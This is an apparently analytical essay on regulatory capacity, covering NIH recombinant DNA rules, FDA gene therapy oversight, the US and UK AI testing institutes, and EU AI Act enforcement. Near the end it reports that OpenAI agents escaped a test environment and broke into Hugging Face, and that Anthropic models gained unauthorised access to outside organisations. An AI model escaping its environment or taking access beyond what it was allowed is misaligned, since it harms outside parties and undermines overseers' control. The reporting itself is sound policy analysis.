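About 80% of recombinant DNA studies used K-12, a laboratory strain of a common gut bacterium. Researchers had grown the strain since the 1920s, and it had become poor at surviving in people. In one NIH experiment to test the danger, scientists put the DNA of a mouse virus into K-12 and gave the bacteria to mice. The virus was far less infectious in this form than on its own.

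The 1976 rules let most research continue under containment, which made it easier to discover that the rules were too strict. A complete moratorium would have prevented many of the experiments that showed the risk was low. With no rules, scientists would have learned the same thing, perhaps sooner, but with much less protection if the original fears had been right.

The loosening also had limits. In 1981 David Baltimore, one of the Asilomar organisers, and Allan Campbell proposed making the guidelines voluntary. In February 1982 the committee voted 17 to 3 for a version that kept them mandatory. The guidelines are still in force, but routine cloning in *E. coli* K-12 remains exempt unless the DNA comes from more dangerous pathogens, according to the University of Oregon's *Guide to the NIH Guidelines* (2026).

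### Early rules and lock-in

NIH could change the rules this quickly because they were conditions on grants, so it did not need a new law. Under the 1978 procedure, NIH published a proposed change at least 30 days before the committee discussed it in public, and the director then decided. NIH revised the guidelines about every three months in the years that followed. Congress, by comparison, took forty years to fix the Toxic Substances Control Act. If one of the 1977 bills had passed, NIH might have needed Congress's permission to relax its rules, although a well-drafted law could have left the details to an agency.

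It also helped that there was hardly an industry yet. The *Summary statement of the Asilomar conference on recombinant DNA molecules* (1975) noted that nobody had found a practical application for the technique. So no established company stood to gain from keeping strict rules that would burden newer competitors.

This is good evidence that early rules need not become permanent when an agency has the power to change them and a committee regularly reviews them. American nuclear regulators, by contrast, built up requirements over decades. But the genetic engineering case was a fairly easy test, because the evidence was reassuring and the scientists who had to follow the rules wanted them relaxed. Nobody found out whether NIH could have tightened the rules just as quickly if an experiment had revealed a serious danger. That would have been especially hard with private companies, which were free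 to ignore the guidelines. A law could have covered everyone, though it would have been harder to change.

### Self-regulation, ethics and weapons

Critics object that the scientists wrote their own rules. The Asilomar organisers decided whom to invite, and nearly all the attendees apart from 21 journalists came from research, government or industry. NIH then both funded the research and regulated its safety, much as the Atomic Energy Commission had promoted and regulated nuclear power. Fredrickson himself writes that molecular biologists believed they had the right to regulate themselves.

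But few people outside the field could have judged the risks in 1975, and the resulting rules were stricter than they needed to be. A group protecting only its own interests would probably have chosen weaker ones. NIH responded to the criticism by adding 14 members to the committee in December 1978, including six who were not biologists.

The complaint that Asilomar ignored ethics is partly right. The programme included a session on ethical and legal concerns, but the main recommendations were about containing dangerous organisms and did not settle whether scientists should ever alter human genes. Berg knew about these wider questions because he had discussed the new biology over dinner in 1970 with Leon Kass, who soon published a widely read article on its social consequences. The narrower agenda probably made it easier to reach agreement in four days.

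The scientists also concentrated on accidents. The Center for Genetics and Society's *Money and murder* describes their fear of inadvertently creating new diseases. In June 1982 the RAC decided against adding a ban on using recombinant DNA to develop biological weapons, because it thought the 1972 international convention already covered this. The Soviet Union had joined that convention but was secretly running a large weapons programme. A clause in the American guidelines would not have stopped that programme, but the committee was relying on a treaty with no inspection system.

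### Gene therapy and the death of Jesse Gelsinger

The RAC later began reviewing gene therapy trials, in which doctors try to treat a disease by adding or changing genes in a patient's cells. It reviewed its first trial in 1989, and the public could hear the risks debated at its meetings. Researchers also needed authorisation from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medicines.

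NIH soon tried to reduce this overlap. In 1995 the two agencies agreed to decide together which trials the committee should review. In July 1996 NIH proposed abolishing the committee and leaving approval entirely to the FDA. It eventually kept the committee but gave up its own power to approve trials.

In September 1999 Jesse Gelsinger, an 18-year-old with an inherited liver disorder, died four days after receiving an experimental gene therapy at the University of Pennsylvania. The FDA found that the researchers had not promptly reported serious side effects in earlier patients. NIH then found that many researchers running similar trials had also failed to report serious side effects to it on time. Both agencies already had the authority to require such reports and did require them, but they lacked the information and had not noticed how much of it was missing.

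The committee had reviewed this trial in 1995, so the death can't be blamed simply on the loosening of the rules. But a public body that compared side effects across trials might have noticed the danger, provided researchers reported them.

Regulators watched gene therapy more closely after 1999, then relaxed again as they gained experience. In 2013 an expert panel commissioned by NIH recommended limiting the RAC to truly novel trials. NIH made that change in 2016, and the committee then reviewed only about 1% of trials. NIH proposed ending these reviews in 2018 and ended them in 2019. The FDA is now mainly responsible for oversight, while local boards check each trial's safety and ethics.

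NIH replaced the RAC with a panel that discussed the wider implications of new biotechnologies. That panel last met in September 2025, before the Trump administration closed it. The FDA has no mandate to judge whether a treatment is socially acceptable, so its growing expertise cannot fully make up for the loss of the panel.

### How the FDA gained expertise

The FDA approved its first gene therapy in 2017. By 2020 its biologics centre, which handles these treatments, had received more than 900 applications for trials of cell and gene therapies. The centre's specialist office, now the Office of Therapeutic Products, later listed 44 licensed products, according to AgencyIQ's *Top cell therapy regulators discuss communications flexibility at FOCR workshop*. The FDA has also promised to build capacity in this field as part of an agreement under which drug companies pay it fees. Some of the centre's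 reviewers also do laboratory research, which helps them follow the science.

George Washington University's *Regulatory Capacity*, by Ann Keller and colleagues, examines how the agency kept up with gene therapy and with CRISPR, a tool for editing DNA. It borrows the term "absorptive capacity" from research on companies, where it means a firm's ability to take in and use outside knowledge. Keller and her colleagues found that public agencies use some of the same strategies as companies, but stand out for also building up knowledge outside their own organizations, which the study calls "convening" and "seeding".

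The FDA had an important advantage over the regulators of connected and automated vehicles, because a company must show it evidence and get its permission before testing a gene therapy on people. The FDA could regulate gene editing through this existing process. Responsibility for vehicles is spread over many bodies. Federal regulators set safety standards for the car and states license the driver, an arrangement that works poorly when software does the driving.

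Posch and colleagues (2023) give more detail in *The capacity challenge*, which appears to come from the same project. They interviewed 33 people, 19 about gene editing and 14 about vehicles, and concluded that in many cases regulators understood the technology as well as the companies did. Well-funded agencies invested in their own expertise. Others drew on outside experts, sometimes because training their own staff would have taken too long. The companies often supported the regulators, since approval signaled to customers that a product was safe or effective.

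These findings are encouraging for anyone who expects regulators to keep up with AI, but they may not apply to a weaker agency. Keller and Taymor (2019), in *Public Sector Technical Capacity*, chose the FDA as a likely "best-case" example because it has unusually strong powers and support from Congress. The sample was also limited to people who agreed to be interviewed, many of them recommended by other interviewees. The project's published interview transcripts date from 2018 to 2020, before the FDA lost thousands of staff.

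### Turnover at the FDA in 2025 and 2026

Much of the turnover was among senior leaders. In June 2025 Vinay Prasad, who then ran the biologics centre, replaced Nicole Verdun as head of the gene therapy office with Vijay Kumar, one of its lead physicians. Kumar stepped down a year later. By then the centre had its sixth director since January 2025, according to BioSpace's *FDA’s cell and gene therapy head steps down after 1 year*. One acting director had lasted only three weeks. The sixth director, Karim Mikhail, also took direct charge of the gene therapy office.

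The changes also affected decisions about treatments. Under Prasad, the FDA rejected several therapies for rare diseases. The biotech company uniQure said that the agency had accepted the company's plan to test a gene therapy for Huntington's disease without a conventional control group, and then appeared to change its mind (Fierce Biotech's *CBER chief Prasad steps aside, deputy takes the reins*). Fierce Biotech reported in June that Mikhail had begun to reverse many of the rejections after Prasad left at the end of April 2026.

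A new director may have good reasons to demand stronger evidence, especially as two patients had died after receiving Elevidys, a gene therapy for a muscle disease. Although Prasad made approval harder in some ways, he also introduced a new route for treatments of extremely rare diseases. But companies plan trials years ahead, and they cannot do so sensibly if the required evidence depends on who is in charge that year.

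The FDA kept its legal authority over gene therapy throughout. Its main problem is staffing, and nobody has published a clear count of how many specialists the gene therapy office itself has lost. In early 2026 the NSCEB, a federal commission, included hiring, training and keeping regulators among its priorities for medical biotechnology in *The Future of Biotechnology Regulation*. By the summer the FDA was trying to hire about 2,200 people across the agency.

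In September the FDA made Mikhail the permanent head of its biologics centre, which one analyst expected to ease worries about further turmoil (Jensen (2026), in *FDA gains ‘continuity’ as Mikhail, Davis named permanent CBER, CDER leaders*). But on 1 December the FDA itself was again getting an acting commissioner, Sara Brenner, and some analysts expect it to have no permanent commissioner for the rest of Trump's term (Gardner (2026), in *Sara Brenner again tapped to lead FDA as ‘acting’ commissioner*).

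## The American and British AI testing institutes

The American and British bodies that test AI models have far less power over those models than the FDA has over gene therapy trials, and they see new models early only because the companies agree to it. The two governments announced these bodies within days of each other in November 2023. As of December 2026, the British institute has several times the money and staff of its American counterpart, and its directors advise the prime minister. The American centre has no permanent director and has stopped publishing its assessments of models.

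The American centre began as the U.S. AI Safety Institute under President Biden. In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Officials said the change reflected a shift towards innovation and standards, according to MeriTalk's *Obernolte Plans to Introduce Bill to Permanently Establish CAISI*. In September 2026 Trump began calling AI "super intelligence", and the centre soon became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The British body also dropped "safety" from its name in 2025 and is now the AI Security Institute (AISI).

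### Mandate and access to models

Both institutes study what advanced models can do, including whether the models could help someone carry out a cyberattack or make a weapon. They also look for weaknesses in the safeguards meant to prevent such misuse. Testing before release is especially useful because the developer still has time to fix what the testers find.

The American centre is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), in the Commerce Department. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes it as the industry's main government contact for testing commercial systems. Its agreements with companies and the standards it helps them write are voluntary. FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework* notes that Congress has never formally authorised the centre.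 The administration can therefore change its name, leadership and duties without a new law.

The British institute has a similar legal status. It is a research organisation within the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and has no regulatory powers of its own. According to AFP's *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*, it tests the most powerful models before their release.

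The American centre has worked with OpenAI and Anthropic since the Biden administration. CDO Magazine's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that the centre has since renegotiated its earlier partnerships to follow Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's directives. In May 2026 it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI covering testing before release (NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*).

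Like the NTSB, the two institutes can only recommend changes. But the NTSB can investigate an airline without its consent, while an AI company that dislikes an institute's findings can give the institute less time with its next model, or none.

### Money and staff

Congress gave the American centre $10 million in fiscal year 2026, the same as in each of the two previous years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. The centre also has a $10 million loan from the Technology Modernization Fund, spread over two years. Transformer's July 2026 article *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* therefore puts its funding for the year at about $15 million.

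The British institute has almost six times that much money and more than three times the staff, according to Transformer. The Associated Press found the British budget to be about eight times as large as the $10 million alone (ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026)). Both comparisons imply a British budget of roughly $80 million to $90 million a year. Transformer's figures also imply that the British institute has up to twice as much money per employee, which can pay for computing power and outside research as well as salaries.

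| | American centre | British institute |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Created by the executive, without an act of Congress | Part of a government department, without regulatory powers |
| Regular budget | $10 million in each of fiscal 2024, 2025 and 2026 | Roughly $80–90 million a year in 2026 |
| Extra money | $10 million loan over two years | £120 million announced in October 2026 |
| Staff | Less than a third of the British number | More than three times the American number |
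| Early access to models | Voluntary | Voluntary |
| Public assessments of models | Stopped in June 2026 | Continuing |
| Leadership in late 2026 | The head of NIST, as acting director | Two directors |

The American centre has hired good people despite its small budget. Transformer says it is widely thought to have some of the strongest technical talent in Washington, including Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher who is its head of AI safety. But it doesn't have many such people. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told Congress in July that people with the right skills could easily earn more in the private sector. He wanted the centre to recruit them for temporary "tours of duty" and agreed that this would take more money.

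The companies have grown much faster than the centre. OpenAI's annualized revenue, which is its recent income scaled up to a full year, was $6 billion in 2024, according to Sherwood News. In August 2026 the Business Times reported that it had passed $40 billion. Over that time the ratio of the centre's regular budget to the revenue of this one company fell from

$10 million ÷ $6 billion = 1/600

to about

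$10 million ÷ $40 billion = 1/4,000.

Including this year's share of the loan raises the second figure to about 1/2,700.

This ratio is a crude measure of the capacity gap. OpenAI earns more when more people pay for the same model, but testing that model before its release costs about the same however many customers it attracts. The ratio also leaves out other developers and any testing by other parts of the government. It could also understate the gap, because more capable models need more kinds of tests.

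A better measure would be the amount of expert time an institute can spend on each major model before its release. If 20 testers examine four major models in one year and 30 testers examine twelve in the next, the staff has grown by half, but each model gets half as much expert time. Other useful measures would be the share of major models the institute gets to test and the share of the serious problems it finds that developers fix before release. Outsiders will struggle to work out these figures for the American centre while it publishes no assessments.

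### The record of testing

Developers usually publish a system card with a major new model, describing its abilities and risks. Transformer looked at OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's card for its Mythos and Fable models. Both listed several vulnerabilities that the British institute had found but none from the American centre.

This is good evidence that the British testers find things the developers consider worth reporting. It is weaker evidence about the American centre, which may have given its findings to officials or companies privately. A system card shows that a developer accepted a finding, but not necessarily that it fixed the problem completely.

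Britain's AI Security Institute also publishes research on open-weight models, which it can test without permission because anyone can download and run them. It compared their hacking abilities with those of closed models, which people can use only through the developer. Two recent open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months.

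Given that result, a government that waits until a dangerous ability appears in a closed model may have only about half a year to act before people can download a similar model. Once thousands of people have copied that model, nobody can withdraw it the way the FAA grounded the 737 MAX.

The American centre also published useful work until June 2026. In November 2025 it compared models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with leading American ones and considered the effects on national security. It evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and has agreed to help the General Services Administration evaluate AI that federal agencies might buy, according to NIST.

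Britain's institute, a public body founded in 2023, now finds weaknesses in the most advanced models. This is evidence against the strongest version of the claim in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* that overseers' understanding of AI does not improve. But the institute's own directors doubt that this is enough. In a letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham in late November 2026 (de Zoete and Burnikell (2026), in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*), they warned that "current safety techniques have significant limitations" and that no reliable evidence showed these techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. The directors believed, though they were highly uncertain, that AI could advance faster than people's ability to oversee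 and control it. Britain's capacity could therefore keep growing while the capacity gap widens.

### How the American centre lost control of its work

In April 2026, the White House removed the centre's new director, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days. Transformer attributes this partly to the administration's dislike of Anthropic. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, and nobody gave a reason (Collins (2026), in *Trump’s head of AI safety agency just resigned*). The head of NIST has since also served as acting director.

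Meanwhile the White House was taking over more of the centre's decisions. It had the centre remove its announcement of the May agreements from the web. In June, officials including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross told the centre to stop publishing its model assessments while the government carried out a new executive order on AI security. The Wall Street Journal reported this in an article that Hindustan Times republished as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. The centre kept testing models internally, but by November it still had not resumed publication, though Congress had started asking about it in August.

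In October the news site The Information reported that three of the centre's senior officials would move to the White House. According to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), they would report to Cairncross and Kratsios, whom Lutnick had invited six months earlier to help manage the centre. In November two former officials told the Associated Press that the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

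The centre had little influence on the most important decisions even before these moves. By July the administration had restricted exports of Mythos and Fable, and had delayed GPT-5.6 before approving it. Transformer reports that the centre seems to have tested Anthropic's model days before the company had to take it offline, and that Fall received a briefing on what the model could do. But the decision resulted from a struggle among the president's advisers, cabinet members and business leaders, and the test results apparently had little effect on it. More staff would have improved the tests, but would not have made anyone pay attention to the results.

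### The case for moving control to security officials

The administration had some good reasons for taking control. Models such as Mythos can carry out cyberattacks, which made AI testing a national security matter. Cairncross and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had argued for giving security more weight in evaluating models. A White House official told The Information that coordination problems with the Commerce Department had shown that the centre's leaders needed to be closer to where the White House makes decisions about AI. That argument is reasonable, given how little the centre's tests had counted in the decisions about Mythos and Fable.

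Security agencies also have secret information about what attackers can already do, which helps testers judge whether a model's hacking skills add much to the danger. A detailed public report on how to get around a model's safeguards could help attackers, although the centre could leave those details out.

The government's testing capacity may therefore have moved rather than vanished. The June order told agencies to set up a voluntary system in which developers can give the government up to 30 days of early access to their most advanced models. Some administration officials complained that the order gave a new group work the centre was already doing, which suggests that the work will continue. The Associated Press also cites people who think closeness to Trump could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money.

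Some public work also continues at the centre and elsewhere in NIST. In July NIST announced a separate platform, the AI Technology Evaluation, for grading models' performance in selected areas (Kelley 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*). In October Scale AI released DualChem, a test it had developed with the centre under an agreement from February 2025. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reports that the test has 600 chemistry questions whose answers could be used for good or harm, and that Scale tried them on about 30 advanced models. The models usually answered even when they recognised that a question might be dangerous, and their willingness to answer did not depend on how the risks compared with the benefits.

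DualChem is useful, and the government chose its subject, but it took 20 months to appear and a private company published it. Partnerships like this can make up for some missing staff if the government, unlike bank supervisors under Basel II, keeps enough experts to choose the tests and judge the results.

States may also fill part of the gap. In November New York launched a testing programme with contributions from more than 80 scientists. But the programme can study only what companies disclose publicly, according to Engadget's *New York will independently test AI models*, so it cannot replace federal access to models before release.

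The claim that capacity moved is thus most plausible for secret testing of cyberattacks and weapons, and much weaker for research that companies, foreign governments and independent scientists could use and check. Critics also worry that the White House could change or suppress findings the industry dislikes. Officials can now do this without the public knowing there was a finding. The White House did not respond to the Associated Press's specific questions about the centre. Even if total testing has grown, the centre is less independent than it was and the public has less information.

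### Attempts to give the centre a legal basis

A law could restore some of that independence. On 25 June 2026 the House Science Committee unanimously approved a bill by Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, that would write the centre into law (Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026)). The bill would authorise $20 million a year and require a study of whether to move the centre out of NIST and give it more powers.

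Obernolte thinks the centre will eventually need about $100 million a year. He proposed an amendment for that amount but withdrew it, saying he could not yet know exactly how much the centre would need. A House rule also prevented the committee from going above $20 million, according to Transformer. The ratio of the centre's funding to OpenAI's revenue in August would be 1 to 2,000 with $20 million and 1 to 400 with $100 million, which is higher than the ratio in 2024.

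The administration has not opposed putting the centre into law. In January, Kratsios called doing so an important part of the president's AI agenda, though he wanted the centre to concentrate on standards. The bill's main problem has been slow progress through Congress. By mid-September it had not reached the House floor, and Obernolte hoped to combine it with other AI bills for a vote in December (Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). If this Congress does not pass it, supporters will have to reintroduce it in the next Congress, which begins in January.

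Democrats will then control both chambers, after an election in which many voters cared about AI (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). That could help the centre, since the senior Democrat on the committee had said she would support the $100 million. But some members of Congress would rather give the power to a security agency. A bipartisan bill introduced in November would require developers to let the National Security Agency review their most powerful models before release, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. Its sponsor, the Democrat Josh Gottheimer, argues that outside testing organisations lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviews. Developers would generally have to follow the agency's recommendations to deploy a model. This would give the government far more authority than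 either testing institute has now, even if the centre itself did not gain that authority.

### The British institute's expansion

The British government announced the extra £120 million for its institute in October 2026, as part of more than £415 million for AI security (techUK's *Budget Bytes* (2026)). How much this adds each year depends on how many years it covers. The Budget also included £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit, which will investigate incidents in which AI agents act out of control (Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026)). Such a unit could eventually do for AI some of what accident investigators do for aviation.

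Burnham is also offering the institute's expertise to other countries, and the institute will publish details of proposed international safety standards before the next G20 summit. But according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, he has only asked companies to be open and to work with the institute. Britain has given its testers more money and influence, but companies can still refuse them access.

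The government also depends on AI companies in other ways. Its new biosecurity initiative will receive up to £200 million in model credits and access from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to techUK. This will help scientists work with the best models, but it could make ministers more reluctant to offend the companies. The initiative is separate from the testing institute, so any effect on the institute would be indirect.

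### Why the two institutes diverged

Neither institute can compel a company to do anything, and both countries face the same models, so legal powers and evidence of danger do not explain the difference. Opposition from developers does not explain it either, because OpenAI publicly called for a stronger American centre, and techUK, which represents British technology companies, asked for more money for the British institute. Developers may like having a respected public tester partly because it makes their products more credible without subjecting them to binding rules.

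Closeness to political leaders is also a poor explanation. Jade Leung, the British institute's chief technology officer, was the prime minister's AI adviser. In September 2026 she became the institute's vice-chair and security adviser to the government's AI Taskforce (Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026)). The institute has had an interim director from GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, and works with the National Cyber Security Centre, yet it has continued to publish. The American government could therefore probably have brought its testers closer to security officials without stopping them from publishing.

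The most convincing explanation is steadier political support in Britain. Prime ministers from both main parties have backed the institute since 2023. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) presents AI security as giving investors confidence and helping businesses adopt the technology. In Washington, by contrast, advisers such as David Sacks warned that overzealous testing could slow innovation. Trump has made winning the AI race against China a priority and has dismissed the need for international guardrails, according to WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*.

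The countries' positions in the industry probably matter too. Most of the leading developers are American, so blocking a model can cost a powerful American company a great deal of money, and senior officials in Washington want to make that decision themselves. Britain has less direct control over the developers, and respected technical expertise is one of its few ways to influence them. This gives any British government a reason to fund its testers well and let them publish.

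Trump's policies explain the American centre's loss of leadership and publications better than its small budget does. Congress has kept its regular funding at $10 million since fiscal year 2024, so the budget was just as small under Biden, whose White House supported the centre. The British institute could face a similar reversal because it too depends on the government of the day, and a future prime minister could stop its reports without repealing a law.

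## New powers and postponed duties under the EU AI Act

The European Commission can now examine a company's AI models without the company's consent, which the British and American testing institutes cannot do. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents about general-purpose models (those that can do many different tasks), demand access to the models, and fine their developers. But six days earlier, an amending law had postponed the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, partly because standards bodies and national governments were not ready. The Commission's AI Office, which enforces the rules on general-purpose models, had 71 people in its two enforcement units that summer.

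### What applies when

The AI Act became law on 1 August 2024 and takes effect in stages. Its bans on practices such as harmful manipulation have applied since February 2025. Developers of general-purpose models have had to publish a summary of the content they used for training, among other duties, since August 2025. If a model could contribute to large-scale harm, for instance through cyberattacks or by escaping human control, its developer must also assess and reduce that risk. But for the first year, the Commission could not investigate or fine a developer that ignored these duties.

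The high-risk rules cover AI systems used for purposes such as hiring, education and migration control, as well as AI built into products already subject to EU safety rules, such as toys. The Digital Omnibus on AI, which amends the Act, postponed the rules for both groups. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, the law was signed on 8 July 2026 and took effect on 27 July.

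| Rule | Original date | New date | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duties for general-purpose models | August 2025 | Unchanged | None |
| Commission's power to investigate and fine their developers | August 2026 | Unchanged | None |
| Duties for stand-alone high-risk systems | August 2026 | December 2027 | 16 months |
| Duties for high-risk systems in regulated products | August 2027 | August 2028 | 12 months |

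The Omnibus also added to the regulators' work. It expanded the AI Office's enforcement role (Orrick, *EU AI Act Update*, 2026) and banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent.

### Reasons for the delay and objections to it

The Commission proposed the delay in November 2025, mainly because the technical standards were late. These standards turn the act's general requirements, such as accuracy and human oversight, into specific procedures and tests. Without them, the maker of a program that screens job applications has to guess how accurate it must be, and the authorities may later disagree. The Commission also pointed out that many member states had been slow to appoint enforcement authorities. It feared that companies would face much higher costs if they had to comply before the standards and authorities were in place.

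These are good reasons for some delay. Without it, a company that takes the law seriously might pay for compliance twice, first by guessing what the standards will require and again when they appear, while a careless competitor does nothing and nobody checks.

Critics feared that the delay would come with weaker rules. One critic, in a report on AI and disinformation described by Agence Europe, thought the EU's simplification of its digital laws could weaken protections such as the automatic logging of what a system does. Mayer-Schönberger and Gasser suspected that American pressure was behind the revision. Even if the rules survive intact, the delay hurts some people and companies. Someone rejected by a biased hiring program in early 2027 will not have the protection the act originally promised by then, and companies that prepared for August 2026 spent money that their slower rivals saved.

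According to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, the Commission proposed that the length of the delay depend on when standards and the means of assessing compliance were ready, with December 2027 as the latest date for most systems. The final law sets fixed dates instead. Fixed dates are easier for companies to plan around, but the duties will not start sooner if the standards are finished early. If the standards are late again, the EU will have to choose between applying rules it is not ready for and passing another delay.

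### Staff at the AI Office

The AI Office took about two years to reach the size the Commission originally planned.

| Date | Staff | Plan at the time |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | About 60 | 140 |
| Autumn 2025 | More than 125 | About 160 by the end of the year |
| Mid-2026 | More than 140 | About 40 more enforcement posts in 2027 |

The figures for 2024 come from Euronews (2024), and those for 2025 from Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*. The staff figure for 2026 comes from a reply to the European Parliament by Henna Virkkunen, the technology commissioner (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*). On these figures, the office seems to have missed its 2025 target by up to 20 people.

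About half of the staff do other work, such as promoting AI research and innovation. The two enforcement units had 71 people in July 2026, according to Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* (2026). Virkkunen said the AI safety unit had more than 40 people, most with technical backgrounds, which implies at least 20 technical specialists. The British institute had about 90 technical staff in August 2025, although it has no law to enforce.

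Axel Voss, a member of the European Parliament, argued in December 2024 that the two enforcement units needed at least 200 people. By that standard, the units had

71 ÷ 200 ≈ 36%

of the staff they needed when their powers took effect, and would have about 56% after filling all 40 new posts. Voss's number is a politician's estimate. The think tank Pour Demain recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030, as Lawfare reports. A smaller team might be enough if it concentrates on the few companies with the most capable models. It can also draw on a panel of 60 independent experts, whom the Commission appointed in June 2026 (ERA Portal Austria's *Commission sets up expert bodies to strengthen AI Act enforcement* (2026)).

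Even the 40 new posts are uncertain. Fortune (2026) reported on 31 July that the EU was expanding the office by 38 people. But according to the European Commission's *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026), the recruitment depends on the 2027 budget, and the Commission may postpone or cancel it. The jobs start with one-year contracts, which the Commission can extend to six years at most, so the office will have to let specialists go once they have gained experience.

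Candidates must be EU citizens, know two EU languages and pass a standard test. In 2025 the office advertised lightly taxed salaries of $55,000 to $120,000, while technical staff at leading AI companies could easily earn more than $1 million, according to Transformer. Hiring took several months, and some applicants accepted other jobs in the meantime. At least two employees left for the British institute, which can hire people of nearly any nationality and pay more than the normal civil service rate.

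The search for a lead scientific adviser shows how slow the process can be. The post was vacant in June 2024 (Agence Europe, *Two positions still to be filled on Commission’s AI Office*, 2024) and still vacant in May 2025, despite dozens of applications (Kroet, *EU Commission still lacking lead scientific advisor on AI*, 2025). The Commission announced the appointment of Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, only at the end of July 2026, days before enforcement began. By then the rules he was to help enforce had applied to developers for almost a year.

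### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office used its new powers within a month. It asked developers of some of the most advanced models how they secure their models, test them with outside experts, and monitor them after release. It also wrote to more than 30 companies that had neither published detailed summaries of their training data nor joined its informal talks on compliance (Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*). This suggests that many companies did little about the duty to publish summaries while nobody could enforce it, though some may have had only older models, for which summaries are not due until August 2027.

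Lawyers describe these first requests differently. Mondaq dates them to 29 August and calls such requests legally binding. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, dates them to 24 August and notes that they were titled "Simple request for information". For some other AI systems, there is no duty to answer a simple request, but a misleading reply can lead to a fine. Whether the first requests were binding may not have mattered much, because Virkkunen said in November that all the companies had answered the questions about safety.

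In July, OpenAI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and data. Anthropic's models also gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during tests. Both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents, but the office found them insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a Euronews report summarised in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). In September, a Commission spokesman warned that the EU could restrict or even recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

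On 6 November the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions, asking how many incidents had occurred, which took place in Europe, which models were involved and what the companies had changed since, according to Diário de Notícias' *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic*. Virkkunen said that the companies had reported incidents as the law requires, but that the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press (ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026)). She added that the companies themselves sometimes did not know what their agents were doing. If so, a legal power to demand information will not be enough, and the office will need to find some things out for itself.

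It is also unclear whether the Commission has authority over the summer's incidents. The act exempts research and testing done before a product is on the market, and some lawyers think this exemption covers the incidents. The Commission can answer that developers of the riskiest models must keep them secure and report serious incidents. But the incidents happened during tests, and not all of the models were on sale, so the companies have a plausible argument against a fine until a court decides. If the lawyers are right, the act has a serious gap, because a model that can break into other companies' systems is dangerous before anyone sells it.

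The Commission does not appear to have fined any developer under these rules by early December 2026. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) describes an open letter in which three organisations and a group of researchers and politicians asked EU leaders to follow the requests with evaluations and, if necessary, fines. They also asked the EU to build the capacity to check what companies declare about their models, such as test results and the computing power used.

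Slow escalation may be sensible, because four months is a short time for a complicated investigation and a weak first case could lead to a court defeat like the EPA's on asbestos. But Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, an organisation that wants active enforcement, argued beforehand that the first three to six months would probably shape enforcement for years (Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*).

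Fines could be large enough to matter. The maximum for a developer of general-purpose models is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini (2026). A company with a turnover of €40 billion could therefore face a fine of up to

0.03 × €40 billion = €1.2 billion.

But a large fine would cause political problems. When the EU announced an €890 million fine for Google under a different law, President Trump accused it of "robbing" American companies and threatened retaliation. The AI Office is part of the Commission, which also handles trade with the United States and wants Europe to attract more AI investment, so its officials are more exposed to such threats than an independent agency's would be.

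### Systems already on the market

The postponement will also leave more high-risk systems outside the rules permanently. Under Article 111 of the act, a system that is on the market before the duties begin has to meet them only if its design changes significantly afterwards. The original act made an exception for systems intended for public authorities, which had to comply by August 2030 in any case. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the Omnibus clarified that a company that lawfully sold one unit before the deadline can keep selling others of the same type and model without meeting the duties.

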